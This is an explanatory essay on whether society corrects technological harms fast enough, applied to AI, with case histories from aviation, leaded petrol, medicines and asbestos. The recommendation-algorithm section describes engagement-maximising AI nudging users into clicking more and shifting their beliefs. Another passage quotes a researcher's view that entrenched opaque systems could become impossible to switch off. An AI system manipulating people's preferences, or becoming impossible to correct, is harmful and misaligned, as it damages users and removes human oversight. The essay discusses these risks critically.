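# Whether society learns from technological failures fast enough to repair the harm

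## The argument and its premises

New technologies regularly harm people in ways nobody planned. Societies have mostly dealt with such harm afterwards, when engineers redesign the product, legislators pass a rule, or courts award damages. Since the mid-2010s, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that this approach was tolerable for older technologies but will work badly for AI. Some point to recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts and videos a person sees on a site such as YouTube or TikTok. They argue that billions of people were using these algorithms before anyone understood the side effects.

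Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. People learn to make a technology safe mainly from its failures.
2. That learning takes time.
3. Harm accumulates in the meantime.
4. AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did, and does more.
5. So harm from AI may outrun repair.

Learning from failure here means changing a design, rule or practice because something went wrong, so that the same failure becomes rarer. A company that sincerely apologises but changes nothing has not learned in this sense.

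Repair means both correction, which is the change that stops a harm from continuing or recurring, and redress, which is compensation or restoration for the people already harmed. One often happens without the other. The correction lag is the time from the first harm to its correction. It consists of the time taken to notice the harm, establish its cause, decide what to do and carry out the change.

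Suppose a tenant in a block of flats falls on a loose stair on 1 March and breaks her wrist. The caretaker thinks she was careless. On 1 April a second tenant falls on the same stair, and the caretaker suspects the stair. A carpenter finds rot under the tread on 10 April. The owners approve the money on 1 June, and the carpenter fits a new tread on 15 June. The correction lag is three and a half months. The owners' deliberations take up the largest part of it, and the carpentry takes two weeks. If the insurer pays the first tenant the following January, that payment is redress, and the repair is complete only then. If the insurer had paid promptly but the owners had left the stair alone, a third tenant would have fallen.

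### What would make the premises true or false

Three of the four premises are empirical: people learn mainly from failure, they learn slowly, and AI spreads unusually fast and does an unusual amount. The fourth, that harm accumulates while people are learning, follows almost automatically if they keep using the technology and it keeps hurting some of them.

The arithmetic is worth doing, because it shows how the speed of spread and the correction lag interact. Suppose that each user suffers harm at a constant rate h per year, that N people use the technology when the first harm occurs, that the number of users doubles every d years, and that correction arrives after L years. The total harm by then is

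h × N × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1).

With a lag of four years and a user base that doubles every four years, total exposure is about 5.8 user-years for each original user. If the user base doubles every year instead, the figure is about 21.6, nearly four times the harm for the same lag. Shortening the lag to two years in that faster case reduces the figure to 4.3. Real adoption levels off, so the formula overstates the harm for long lags, but it still shows that fast deployment is dangerous only when correction is slow by comparison. A company that can release software to everyone within a week can usually change it for everyone just as quickly, once someone decides that it should.

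The claim about failure has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that only failure can teach, because nobody can foresee the harm. On the weak reading, people could foresee much of it but in practice wait until it happens. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, lean towards the strong reading, arguing that people struggle to foresee harms they have not seen before, even ones that look predictable in hindsight. In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024), a group of computing researchers lean towards the weak reading. They call many harmful effects "willfully unforeseen", and they blame employers who reward staff for writing code rather than for assessing its wider effects, and developers who work far from the people their products affect. If they are right, changing what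 employers reward would prevent a good deal of harm without anyone first having to learn from it.

People also don't reliably learn from failure. YouTube's recommendation algorithm suggested violent and inappropriate videos to children in 2017, and TikTok's recommended videos of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to young users in 2021. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023), by a group of AI ethics researchers and teachers, cites both cases and attributes such repetitions largely to practitioners not knowing about the earlier incident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classifier accuracy, argues that AI developers have also yet to learn the lessons of disasters outside computing. Such failures to learn make the argument bleaker in one way, because society may not learn even after a delay. They also weaken the inference from "people learn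 from failure" to "people must fail in order to learn", because the lessons were already available.

In *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told a television interviewer that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had started a race. Rival companies felt that they had to deploy or lose to Microsoft, he said, and they could not deploy that quickly "and also get it right". His remark combines a claim about how fast products reach users with a claim about how much care competition leaves room for. These are separate claims, since a company could in principle ship quickly after long testing. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, one participant defends the view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development and will continue to do so. If he is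 right, institutions have more time than Harris supposes. He concedes that his claim is too loose to turn into a question for a forecasting site, though he thinks that people can test it.

### A moderate conclusion and an extreme one

"Harm may outrun repair" can mean two quite different things.

The moderate version is that AI will do avoidable harm and that repair will come late. The first three premises are enough to support that conclusion for technologies in general. Cars, for example, killed people while engineers and legislators worked out what to do about it, and explaining that delay doesn't require a premise about unusual speed. Only the claim that AI will do worse than cars did, leaving more unrepaired harm than before, also needs the fourth premise, about AI's speed and reach. That claim fails if the correction lag for AI is short enough to make up for the speed.

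The extreme version of the argument is that some AI failure will leave nobody able to repair anything. This does not follow from the four premises, even if all of them are true. It needs a further premise, that some AI failure would be both irreversible, meaning that it could not be undone, and large enough to destroy the means of correction. With that premise, most of the discussion of speed becomes irrelevant, because if the first serious failure is also the last, a correction lag of one day is as useless as one of ten years. The extreme version still needs the strong reading of the premise about learning from failure, because people who could see the disaster coming would have a chance to avoid it.

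Evidence for one version of the argument is often not evidence for the other. For example, a slow response by a carmaker or a social media company supports the moderate conclusion but barely changes the case for the extreme one.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives the best-known statement of the contrast in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2015), which describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He writes that people have traditionally gained this wisdom by learning from mistakes. They developed fire alarms and extinguishers after inventing fire, and driving schools, seat belts and airbags after inventing the car. Wisdom could fall behind for a while because it would catch up when needed. Tegmark rejects this strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI. He argues that people should develop the wisdom in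 advance and get things right the first time, since "that might be the only time we'll have".

Tegmark argues for the extreme conclusion and says that losing the race would lead to extinction. But his brief essay lists strong AI alongside nuclear weapons without arguing that it belongs there. Nuclear weapons also fit his contrast less well than they seem to. He notes that the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times, and people can learn from such near misses. Society may therefore get several chances to learn from a dangerous technology's failures before one it cannot recover from, although relying on this means relying partly on luck.

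In a second, less quoted part of the essay, Tegmark asks why wisdom is so scarce. His answer, which he credits to the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, is incentives. Each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On this account, people knew about climate change but had no incentive to act first, so the correction lag came mainly from delay in deciding to act rather than from slow learning.

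### Recommendation algorithms as the precedent

Fire and cars are only loosely comparable to software. From the early 2020s, critics could use a closer comparison, engagement ranking, which orders posts or videos by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, react or share.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem on a World Economic Forum podcast, summarised in Wright (2022), *Rise of the machines*. An algorithm built to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by nudging them, hundreds of times a day, into becoming people who click more, which also shifts their beliefs. Russell gives the researchers the benefit of the doubt about their intentions. He adds that once an algorithm earns a company a lot of money, staff who know about the effect may have no power to change it. In Wright's summary, Russell discusses this as a present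 harm, alongside facial recognition and automation, rather than as a forecast of how later AI will develop.

Harris and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, did make it a forecast. Harris recalled in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026) that people inside AI laboratories telephoned the two of them in January 2023, and he dates his shift from social media to AI to those calls. Within weeks, before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, they were giving a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" (transcript at The Singju Post). They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. It was a simple system that only chose what to show people, yet it brought addiction, polarisation and false news, which they said nobody intended because engineers were trying to maximise engagement. They argued that humanity lost that first encounter and still had not repaired the harm, because media, elections and children's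 social lives had become entangled with the platforms. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, was the second contact, and they wanted to act before the same entanglement set in. To convey the pace, Raskin said that the number of people using the new image generators had grown from perhaps a hundred in January 2022 to ten million by the time of the talk.

The precedent bears only on the moderate conclusion, as Harris and Raskin made clear. They told the audience that they had not come to discuss AI that improves itself and escapes control, which they called a real but separate concern. In a later interview, also on The Singju Post, Harris described the AI behind social media as narrow, misaligned and gone "rogue", which links the two concerns more closely than the talk did. A company can still alter a feed that makes people angrier, and a government can still regulate it, so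 the history of such feeds cannot show that some later system will be beyond anyone's control.

The precedent supports even the moderate conclusion only to the extent that the harm can be traced to a particular technology or a feature of it. Some critics doubt that the algorithm caused the harm. In Northeastern University's *Can Social Media Be Fixed?*, a researcher reports that readers of his group's article had asked whether the trouble came from the recommendation algorithm or from virality, the way gossip spreads among people. To the extent that virality was the cause, the episode is a lesson about connecting billions of people to one another, and AI has a smaller part in it than Harris and Raskin suppose.

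### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described the entanglement that worried Harris and Raskin, which later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. To prevent a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily because few people depend on it, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

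A technology is hard to change in the later stage partly for physical reasons, such as lead times and scale, and partly for political ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty at that stage to groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue. Russell's researchers, who knew what their algorithm did but could not change it, worked in a company that had become such a group.

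The dilemma also explains why the parts of the correction lag tend to lengthen one another. Because little is known about a technology early on, it takes longer to notice a harm and trace its cause. Meanwhile, more people come to depend on the technology, which makes it take longer to decide on a change and carry it out. A one-year delay in noticing a harm can therefore delay its correction by more than a year.

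Some AI researchers expected the same of AI before ChatGPT existed. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 of them about the risks of advanced systems. *Interview with David Duvenaud* records a machine-learning professor's view that by the time people realise opaque systems are making most of society's decisions, it will be too late to stop them, because switching them off would wreck the economy and those with a stake in the status quo would push objectors aside. In *Interview with cvgig*, a computational neuroscientist complained that companies pay for small gains in performance and that researchers try to understand their systems only when progress stalls. Gates's interviewees disagreed about whether very capable systems would depart dangerously from what their designers intended. Common reasons for doubt included that ordinary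 development would solve the problem and that testing would catch faults before release. If testing did that, the lessons would not have to come from harm to the public.

Collingridge and Tegmark give nearly opposite advice about the same difficulty. Tegmark wants people to acquire wisdom before they need it. Collingridge thought that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and he focused on keeping decisions reversible and technologies open to change, so that people could correct mistakes without great harm once they discovered them. For most harms his advice seems safer, because it does not depend on prediction. But it does not help with a failure that removes the ability to change course. To avoid that kind of failure, people would still need the wisdom Tegmark asks for, which Collingridge doubted they could acquire in advance.

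## Whether people and organisations learn mainly from failure

Collingridge's advice to keep technologies open to change is useful only if people change them after something goes wrong. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was confident that they do. He thought most safety comes from mistakes, and a society that tries too hard to avoid them ends up in more danger.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

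Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), attacked a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm. Nobody can show that about something really new, so the rule amounts to a ban. The ban can do harm that is easy to miss, because the untried thing might have been safer than what people use now. The website Contemporary Thinkers summarises one of his examples: if a regulator bans a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one they know much less about. Wildavsky also claimed that most improvements in medicine, public health and product design came from trial and error. He preferred resilience, which means learning from error how to recover in better shape, to anticipation, which means trying to prevent the error.

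On 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the biggest risk of all. He replied that accidents happen because risk is part of life. That may be true, but he could have given the same reply after almost any accident.

Wildavsky made an exception for some large-scale harm, which he thought society should act in advance to prevent. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepted that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. So he and Tegmark agree that society should try to prevent unrecoverable failures, but disagree about how many technologies could cause one.

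His argument mainly supports trying things, not letting people get hurt. People also learn from trials that go well, and many errors can happen in a laboratory. He also assumes that people who see an error will learn from it. Researchers have tested that assumption, with mixed results.

### Rockets and a statistical trap

Rocket launches are a convenient test because whether a rocket reached orbit is clear and hard to hide. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined how an organisation's past successes and failures affected its chance of a failed launch. It covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail on later launches than those that had not. The study also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept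 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures, against 34% of the knowledge from successes. These percentages come from a statistical model of how quickly the apparent effect of past launches fades, and the study did not test what engineers remembered.

These numbers would be good support for the premise if the method were sound. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the usual method tends to find learning from failure where there isn't any. They simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with the same 1% chance of failing, so that by construction nobody learned anything. Then they fitted the standard equation:

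chance of failure now = α + β₁ × (successes so far) + β₂ × (failures so far) + error.

Both coefficients should have been zero, but in the example β₂ was −0.031 and statistically significant. That would mean each past failure cut the risk of another by about three percentage points, when the risk was only 1% to begin with.

The reason becomes clear when the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. Each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the run's count of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The true risk never changes, so the equation offsets this apparent rise with an estimate that past failures lower the risk. Running totals also drift in a way that makes the ordinary tests of significance unreliable.

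Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those with this design. They urge caution about its result but don't claim it is false, since its other controls may have weakened the effect. Their field seems to have accepted the point. The judges who gave the paper a prize wrote in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) that the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions".

Bennett and Snyder then used a safer method to test whether a death within a day of one liver transplant made a death after the hospital's next transplant less likely. Their data covered 111,719 transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. If anything, a death made another more likely, by 0.74 percentage points on a base of about 1.2%, and deaths further back made no clear difference. This is evidence only against quick learning. They looked back over ten operations, which cover roughly three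 months because transplants at a hospital were about nine days apart on average. Their test would therefore not detect learning at a hospital that spent half a year redesigning its procedures.

The launch industry's record is also less encouraging than the study suggests. About one launch in eleven failed in Madsen and Desai's sample. NASA counted 142 failures in 2,309 orbital launches between 1989 and 2017, or one in sixteen, which is a modest improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from the worst companies going bankrupt rather than from companies learning. The Space Review reports that inexperienced companies fail on 57% of their second flights and 33% of their third, and attributes the drop as much to companies that did not survive their second launch as to lessons learned.

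### Surgeons and quiz-takers

The evidence on individuals points the opposite way from the launch study. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years and 6,516 operations. The surgeons were taking up a new form of bypass surgery, performed while the heart is still beating. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

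A large increase in a surgeon's own past successes (one standard deviation) was associated with a 46% improvement in outcomes, and the same increase in the surgeon's own past failures with a 76% deterioration. But a surgeon's results were 37.5% better when other surgeons at the same hospital had failed more often, while the other surgeons' successes made no measurable difference. KC and colleagues suggest that a surgeon tends to blame bad luck or a hard case when her own patient dies, but blames the other surgeon when someone else's patient dies, and so looks for a lesson only in the other surgeon's failure.

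The statistical trap does not explain the harmful effect of a surgeon's own failures, because it would make past failures look helpful. But a surgeon's skill may be declining for some other reason, in which case past deaths would predict further deaths whatever she learned from them. The finding about colleagues is statistically weaker, since it is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

Later studies of heart surgeons suggest that the number and timing of failures matter. *Giving up learning from failures?* (Lee and Park, 2024), a study of 307 surgeons at 133 California hospitals, found that surgeons learn from their own failures only up to a threshold. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) found that recent failures harm performance, though less so when the surgeon works with a familiar team.

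Laboratory experiments at first seemed to show that people learn less from failure than from success. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach reported five studies with 1,674 participants. People guessed the answers to questions with two options, learned whether they were right, and later took a test on the same material. Because there were only two options, learning that a guess was wrong also revealed the correct answer. Chicago Booth reports that telemarketers who were told they were right scored 62% on the later test, while those told they were wrong scored 48%. In a version with symbols from an ancient script, the scores were 80% and 59%. Participants who watched somebody else guess wrongly learned as much as those who watched somebody guess correctly. Fishbach takes this as a strong clue that people stop paying attention when their self-esteem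 is at stake.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* offers another explanation, that people who learn nothing tend to repeat their first answer, which helps their score if that answer was right and hurts it if it was wrong. Suppose that 39% of each group learn the answer and that two-thirds of the rest repeat their original guess. The success group then scores 80% and the failure group 59%, exactly as in the experiment with symbols, although both groups have learned the same amount. This explanation also fits the result for onlookers, who have no earlier guess to repeat. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”* accepts that consistency may explain the results of some experiments but denies that it explains the original ones, where people had no reason to stand by a guess after hearing that it was wrong.

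The effect is easy to reproduce, but it is also easy to remove. Keith and colleagues, in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated by Loss-Framing and Corrective Feedback* (2022), reproduced it in two experiments with 520 people. It disappeared when participants lost money for wrong answers instead of earning money for right ones, or when they received extra corrective feedback. *Learning from failure* (2024) reproduced it again in six experiments with 1,306 people. But when the researchers briefly explained the underlying rule afterwards, people who had failed learned as well as the others, and under some conditions better. In a recent review, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026), Fishbach maintains that people learn less from failure than from success. She adds that they learn more from guessing wrong and then seeing the answer than from reading the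 question and answer together.

People in these studies learned fairly well from failure when it was someone else's or when somebody explained what had gone wrong. Airlines routinely arrange for both, although findings from quizzes may not carry over to plane crashes.

### Why aviation learns well

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that accidents and attacks killed one airline passenger for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 they killed one for every 13.7 million, so the risk fell by a factor of about 39. This is partly due to better engines, navigation and weather forecasting, but also to three arrangements for learning from failure.

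The first is independent investigation. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and can therefore criticise it. Flight recorders help a great deal because they usually survive the crash and show what the aircraft and crew did.

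Airlines also collect reports of near misses, which the United States learned to do after a fatal crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Some compilers of AI incident databases have since used aviation as their model.

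Protection from punishment matters because people hide failures. In *Hidden failures*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) found that people were reluctant to share their failures even when the failures were more informative than their successes, a result based on 11 samples with 1,238 participants. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asks executives what share of failures in their organisations deserve blame. The executives usually answer 2% to 5%. When she asks what share are treated as blameworthy, they say 70% to 90%.

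Finally, regulators can ground an aircraft. In January 2013 batteries overheated on two of Boeing's new 787s within about ten days. Nobody had died, but the FAA grounded the American fleet and regulators elsewhere did the same. By April the FAA had approved a redesigned battery with a fireproof enclosure, well over a year before investigators finished their report on the first fire. It did not wait for a full explanation because engineers can contain a fire without knowing exactly why it started.

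### The Boeing 737 MAX

Six years later the same regulator and manufacturer did much worse. Boeing had given the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading, and had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain's report left out important details, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning with a different crew. It crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

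People noticed the first Boeing 737 MAX crash within minutes and soon identified a cause. Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines that a false sensor reading could force the nose down, and had pointed pilots to an existing emergency procedure. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so two days later. The FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

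Four and a half months passed between the first crash and the American grounding, and nearly all of that time was spent deciding whether to ground the aircraft. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the certification work. Boeing and its customers would have paid for an early grounding, while passengers bore the risk of waiting. Aviation's investigators and recorders revealed the danger, but that knowledge did not lead to action soon enough.

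### Learning before anyone is hurt

Engineers discover many faults without a disaster. They calculate the loads on a wing, then bend a real one much further than it should ever bend in service. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators. These are failures in a sense, and people learn from them without harm to the public. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a nose-down fault within seconds and respond correctly, but two crews facing confusing alarms failed to do so.

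Near misses come closer to real conditions, but organisations often misread them as successes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai gives the example of two space shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission went ahead and NASA did little to follow it up. Early the next year foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, which was lost with its crew of seven. An investigative panel then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business. Although the physical warning was much the same on both flights, Desai thinks NASA responded differently because it had counted the Atlantis mission as a success.

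People sometimes act on theory alone. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists worldwide to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the products might be infectious, although nobody was known to have fallen ill. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Officials later relaxed the rules as experience and further experiments suggested the danger was smaller than feared.

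Wildavsky could fairly reply that the pause delayed useful research over a hazard that nobody ever demonstrated. But the delay was short and reversible, and scientists used the time to find out more. The case also had an unusual advantage because the people who saw the risk were doing the experiments themselves and could stop without having to persuade a manufacturer.

### When failure teaches

People learn most from a failure when they can see it and tell what caused it. A crash meets both conditions. The death of a very sick patient is just as visible, but its cause is often unclear, so a surgeon can blame bad luck. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the research showing organisations learn from failure comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures fairly rare, and that how well organisations learn elsewhere remains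 uncertain.

Wanting failures to be rare conflicts somewhat with wanting enough of them to learn from. Airlines manage both because each one seldom has a serious accident, but together they make tens of millions of flights a year, many in the same models of aircraft, and they pool their reports. By comparison, launch organisations made about 80 orbital attempts a year between 1989 and 2017, with many different rockets. People can learn much less from a technology that rarely fails anywhere, or whose users keep their failures secret.

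The failure must also leave somebody able to apply the lesson. Competitors can study the mistakes of a rocket company that goes bankrupt, but nobody would be left to study a failure that killed everyone. The people able to change the design also need to face serious enough consequences for leaving it alone. In the case of the 737 MAX, they did not face them until the second crash.

The premise that people learn mainly from failure is therefore too strong. None of these studies measured how much of our knowledge about safety came from disasters and how much from theory or testing. Most of them compare failures with successes, and their results conflict. The claim that only failure can teach is false, as the history of DNA research shows. A weaker version holds up better, because institutions with good information often wait to act until people have died. NASA had seen foam strike a shuttle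 before it lost Columbia, and the FAA had its estimate of future crashes three months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The later disasters added some knowledge, but their main effect was to force a decision.

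## How long it took to correct harms from earlier technologies

If disasters mainly force people to make decisions, as they did with the space shuttle and the 737 MAX, most of the delay in correcting a harm should be time spent deciding. A few older technologies have histories detailed enough to check this.

Checking how long correction took requires a start and an end for each part of the lag. Noticing runs from the first harm until somebody reports that the technology seems to be hurting people. Attribution ends when the evidence convinces most independent experts that the technology is the cause. Deciding ends with a binding order or a manufacturer's commitment to change the product, and carrying out the decision ends when the harmful use stops. The parts overlap, because authorities sometimes act before anyone has settled the cause. The total also depends on whether one stops counting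 when the first country ends the harmful use or when the last one does.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General wrote to the company, and Midgley replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history by Needleman and Gee for the European Environment Agency, describes the exchange.

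Leaded gasoline went on sale in early 1923. In October 1924, five men who made its lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and another 35 developed severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites.

The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might show otherwise and urged the government to continue the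 research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors carried out and paid for all the studies of the additive.

Robert Kehoe, the leading industry scientist, compared workers who handled gasoline's lead additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be doing much harm. Critics objected that the second group was breathing the fumes too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and took the lead he found in them as confirmation. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had run into lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, showed that modern people carried at least a hundred times the natural amount, which meant that all of Kehoe's comparison groups had been contaminated.

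Patterson's paper, published 42 years after the first sale, reasonably marks when the harm to the general public was noticed. Deciding to act took another 11 years. Congress held hearings in 1966, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, and the manufacturers fought the order in court until they lost in 1976. Carrying out the decision in the United States took 19 more years, until 1995, for a total lag of 72 years.

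The decision to regulate lead came before researchers had finished attributing harm to it. The appeal court accepted that regulators could act before anyone proved harm. Herbert Needleman did not publish his study of lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children until 1979. It found that children with more lead in their teeth tended to have lower IQs.

By this count, deciding was not the largest part of the lag. But the count understates the decision-makers' responsibility. Henderson had described the danger in 1925, and nobody confirmed it for 40 years, in large part because the government failed to fund the research its own committee wanted. If Henderson's warning counts as noticing the harm, noticing took two years and attribution took 54.

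The rest of the world took much longer to follow the United States in phasing out leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which led the campaign to end its use. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that most of Africa had stopped by 2006 and the Asia-Pacific region by 2007. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 98 years after leaded petrol was first sold and 45 years after the American court ruling.

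Most Americans benefited from the phase-out of leaded petrol sooner than its end date suggests. Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the amount of lead they put in petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. By 1991 children's levels had fallen by about three-quarters. But the effects on children already exposed were mostly permanent, so the phase-out did little to repair the harm already done.

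The health evidence was only part of the reason for the decision to remove lead from petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet a new clean-air law, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. Needleman and Gee remark that "poisoning a technology was more important than poisoning people". Needleman also recalls a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company's economists expected petrol sales to level off and saw no point in spending $100 million on a safer additive.

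Needleman was a leading party to this dispute, and people at DuPont might remember the dinner differently. But comparing Germany and Britain also suggests that money mattered. Both governments had access to much the same science, and both decided in 1971 to reduce lead. Germany imposed its first limit in 1972 and a stricter one in 1976, as planned. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, postponed its reductions until European law required them.

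In *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) lists leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and ozone-depleting chemicals as dangers that people did not sufficiently understand until too late. He also says that critics had little influence because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to contest. The second explanation fits the history of leaded petrol better.

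### Medicines

Medicines provide hundreds of cases besides the notorious one of leaded petrol. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for medicines that regulators or manufacturers had taken off the market between 1950 and 2014. They found 644, and kept 462 after removing herbal and over-the-counter products, products withdrawn for commercial reasons and a few unusual cases. For each medicine they recorded the dates of its launch, the earliest published report of the side effect, and its first withdrawal in any country.

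The median time from the first report of harm to a medicine's first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of cases took between one and 15 years. For medicines launched after 1960, the year before the thalidomide scandal broke, the median was three years. First reports also came sooner for these medicines, a median of four years after launch, compared with eight for the whole collection.

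It is less clear whether regulators have kept getting faster since 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found that, for medicines launched after that year, the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently get shorter, and side effects that doctors reported sooner did not lead to sooner action. But they also note that from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of all the withdrawals they studied.

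The method is biased towards finding that withdrawals have become faster, because a medicine launched in 2005 could enter the collection only if it was withdrawn within nine years. If regulators had become much faster after 1960, this bias should have made the improvement easier to see.

Regulators often acted without waiting for strong proof. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to particular patients. That share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% in the 2000s, though the later figure covers only a small number of medicines. Better evidence usually takes longer to collect, which may have offset some of the time saved by faster reporting.

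The study measures the time until the first country withdrew each medicine. Like the American date for lead, this understates how long many other countries took. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew fewer of them, and usually later.

Three years is still much faster than any correction in the history of leaded petrol. Doctors expect medicines to have side effects and publish what they see. A regulator also already has the power to revoke a medicine's licence, whereas the EPA did not exist until 1970.

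### Asbestos and the ozone layer

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. A government study in 1930 established that the dust scarred the lungs, and rules to control it in factories followed in 1931, but they did little for builders, shipyard workers and others who handled asbestos elsewhere. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, a century after the inspectors' report. In the United States, a court overturned most of a 1989 ban, and the EPA did not ban white asbestos until 2024.

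Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. By then, the victim may have changed jobs several times and the employer may have closed. Each newly discovered disease also led to new arguments about how much dust was safe and which kinds of fibre were to blame. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the eventual toll from mesothelioma in the hundreds of thousands. Some victims won compensation in court, and in 1982 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, sought bankruptcy protection because of the volume of claims.

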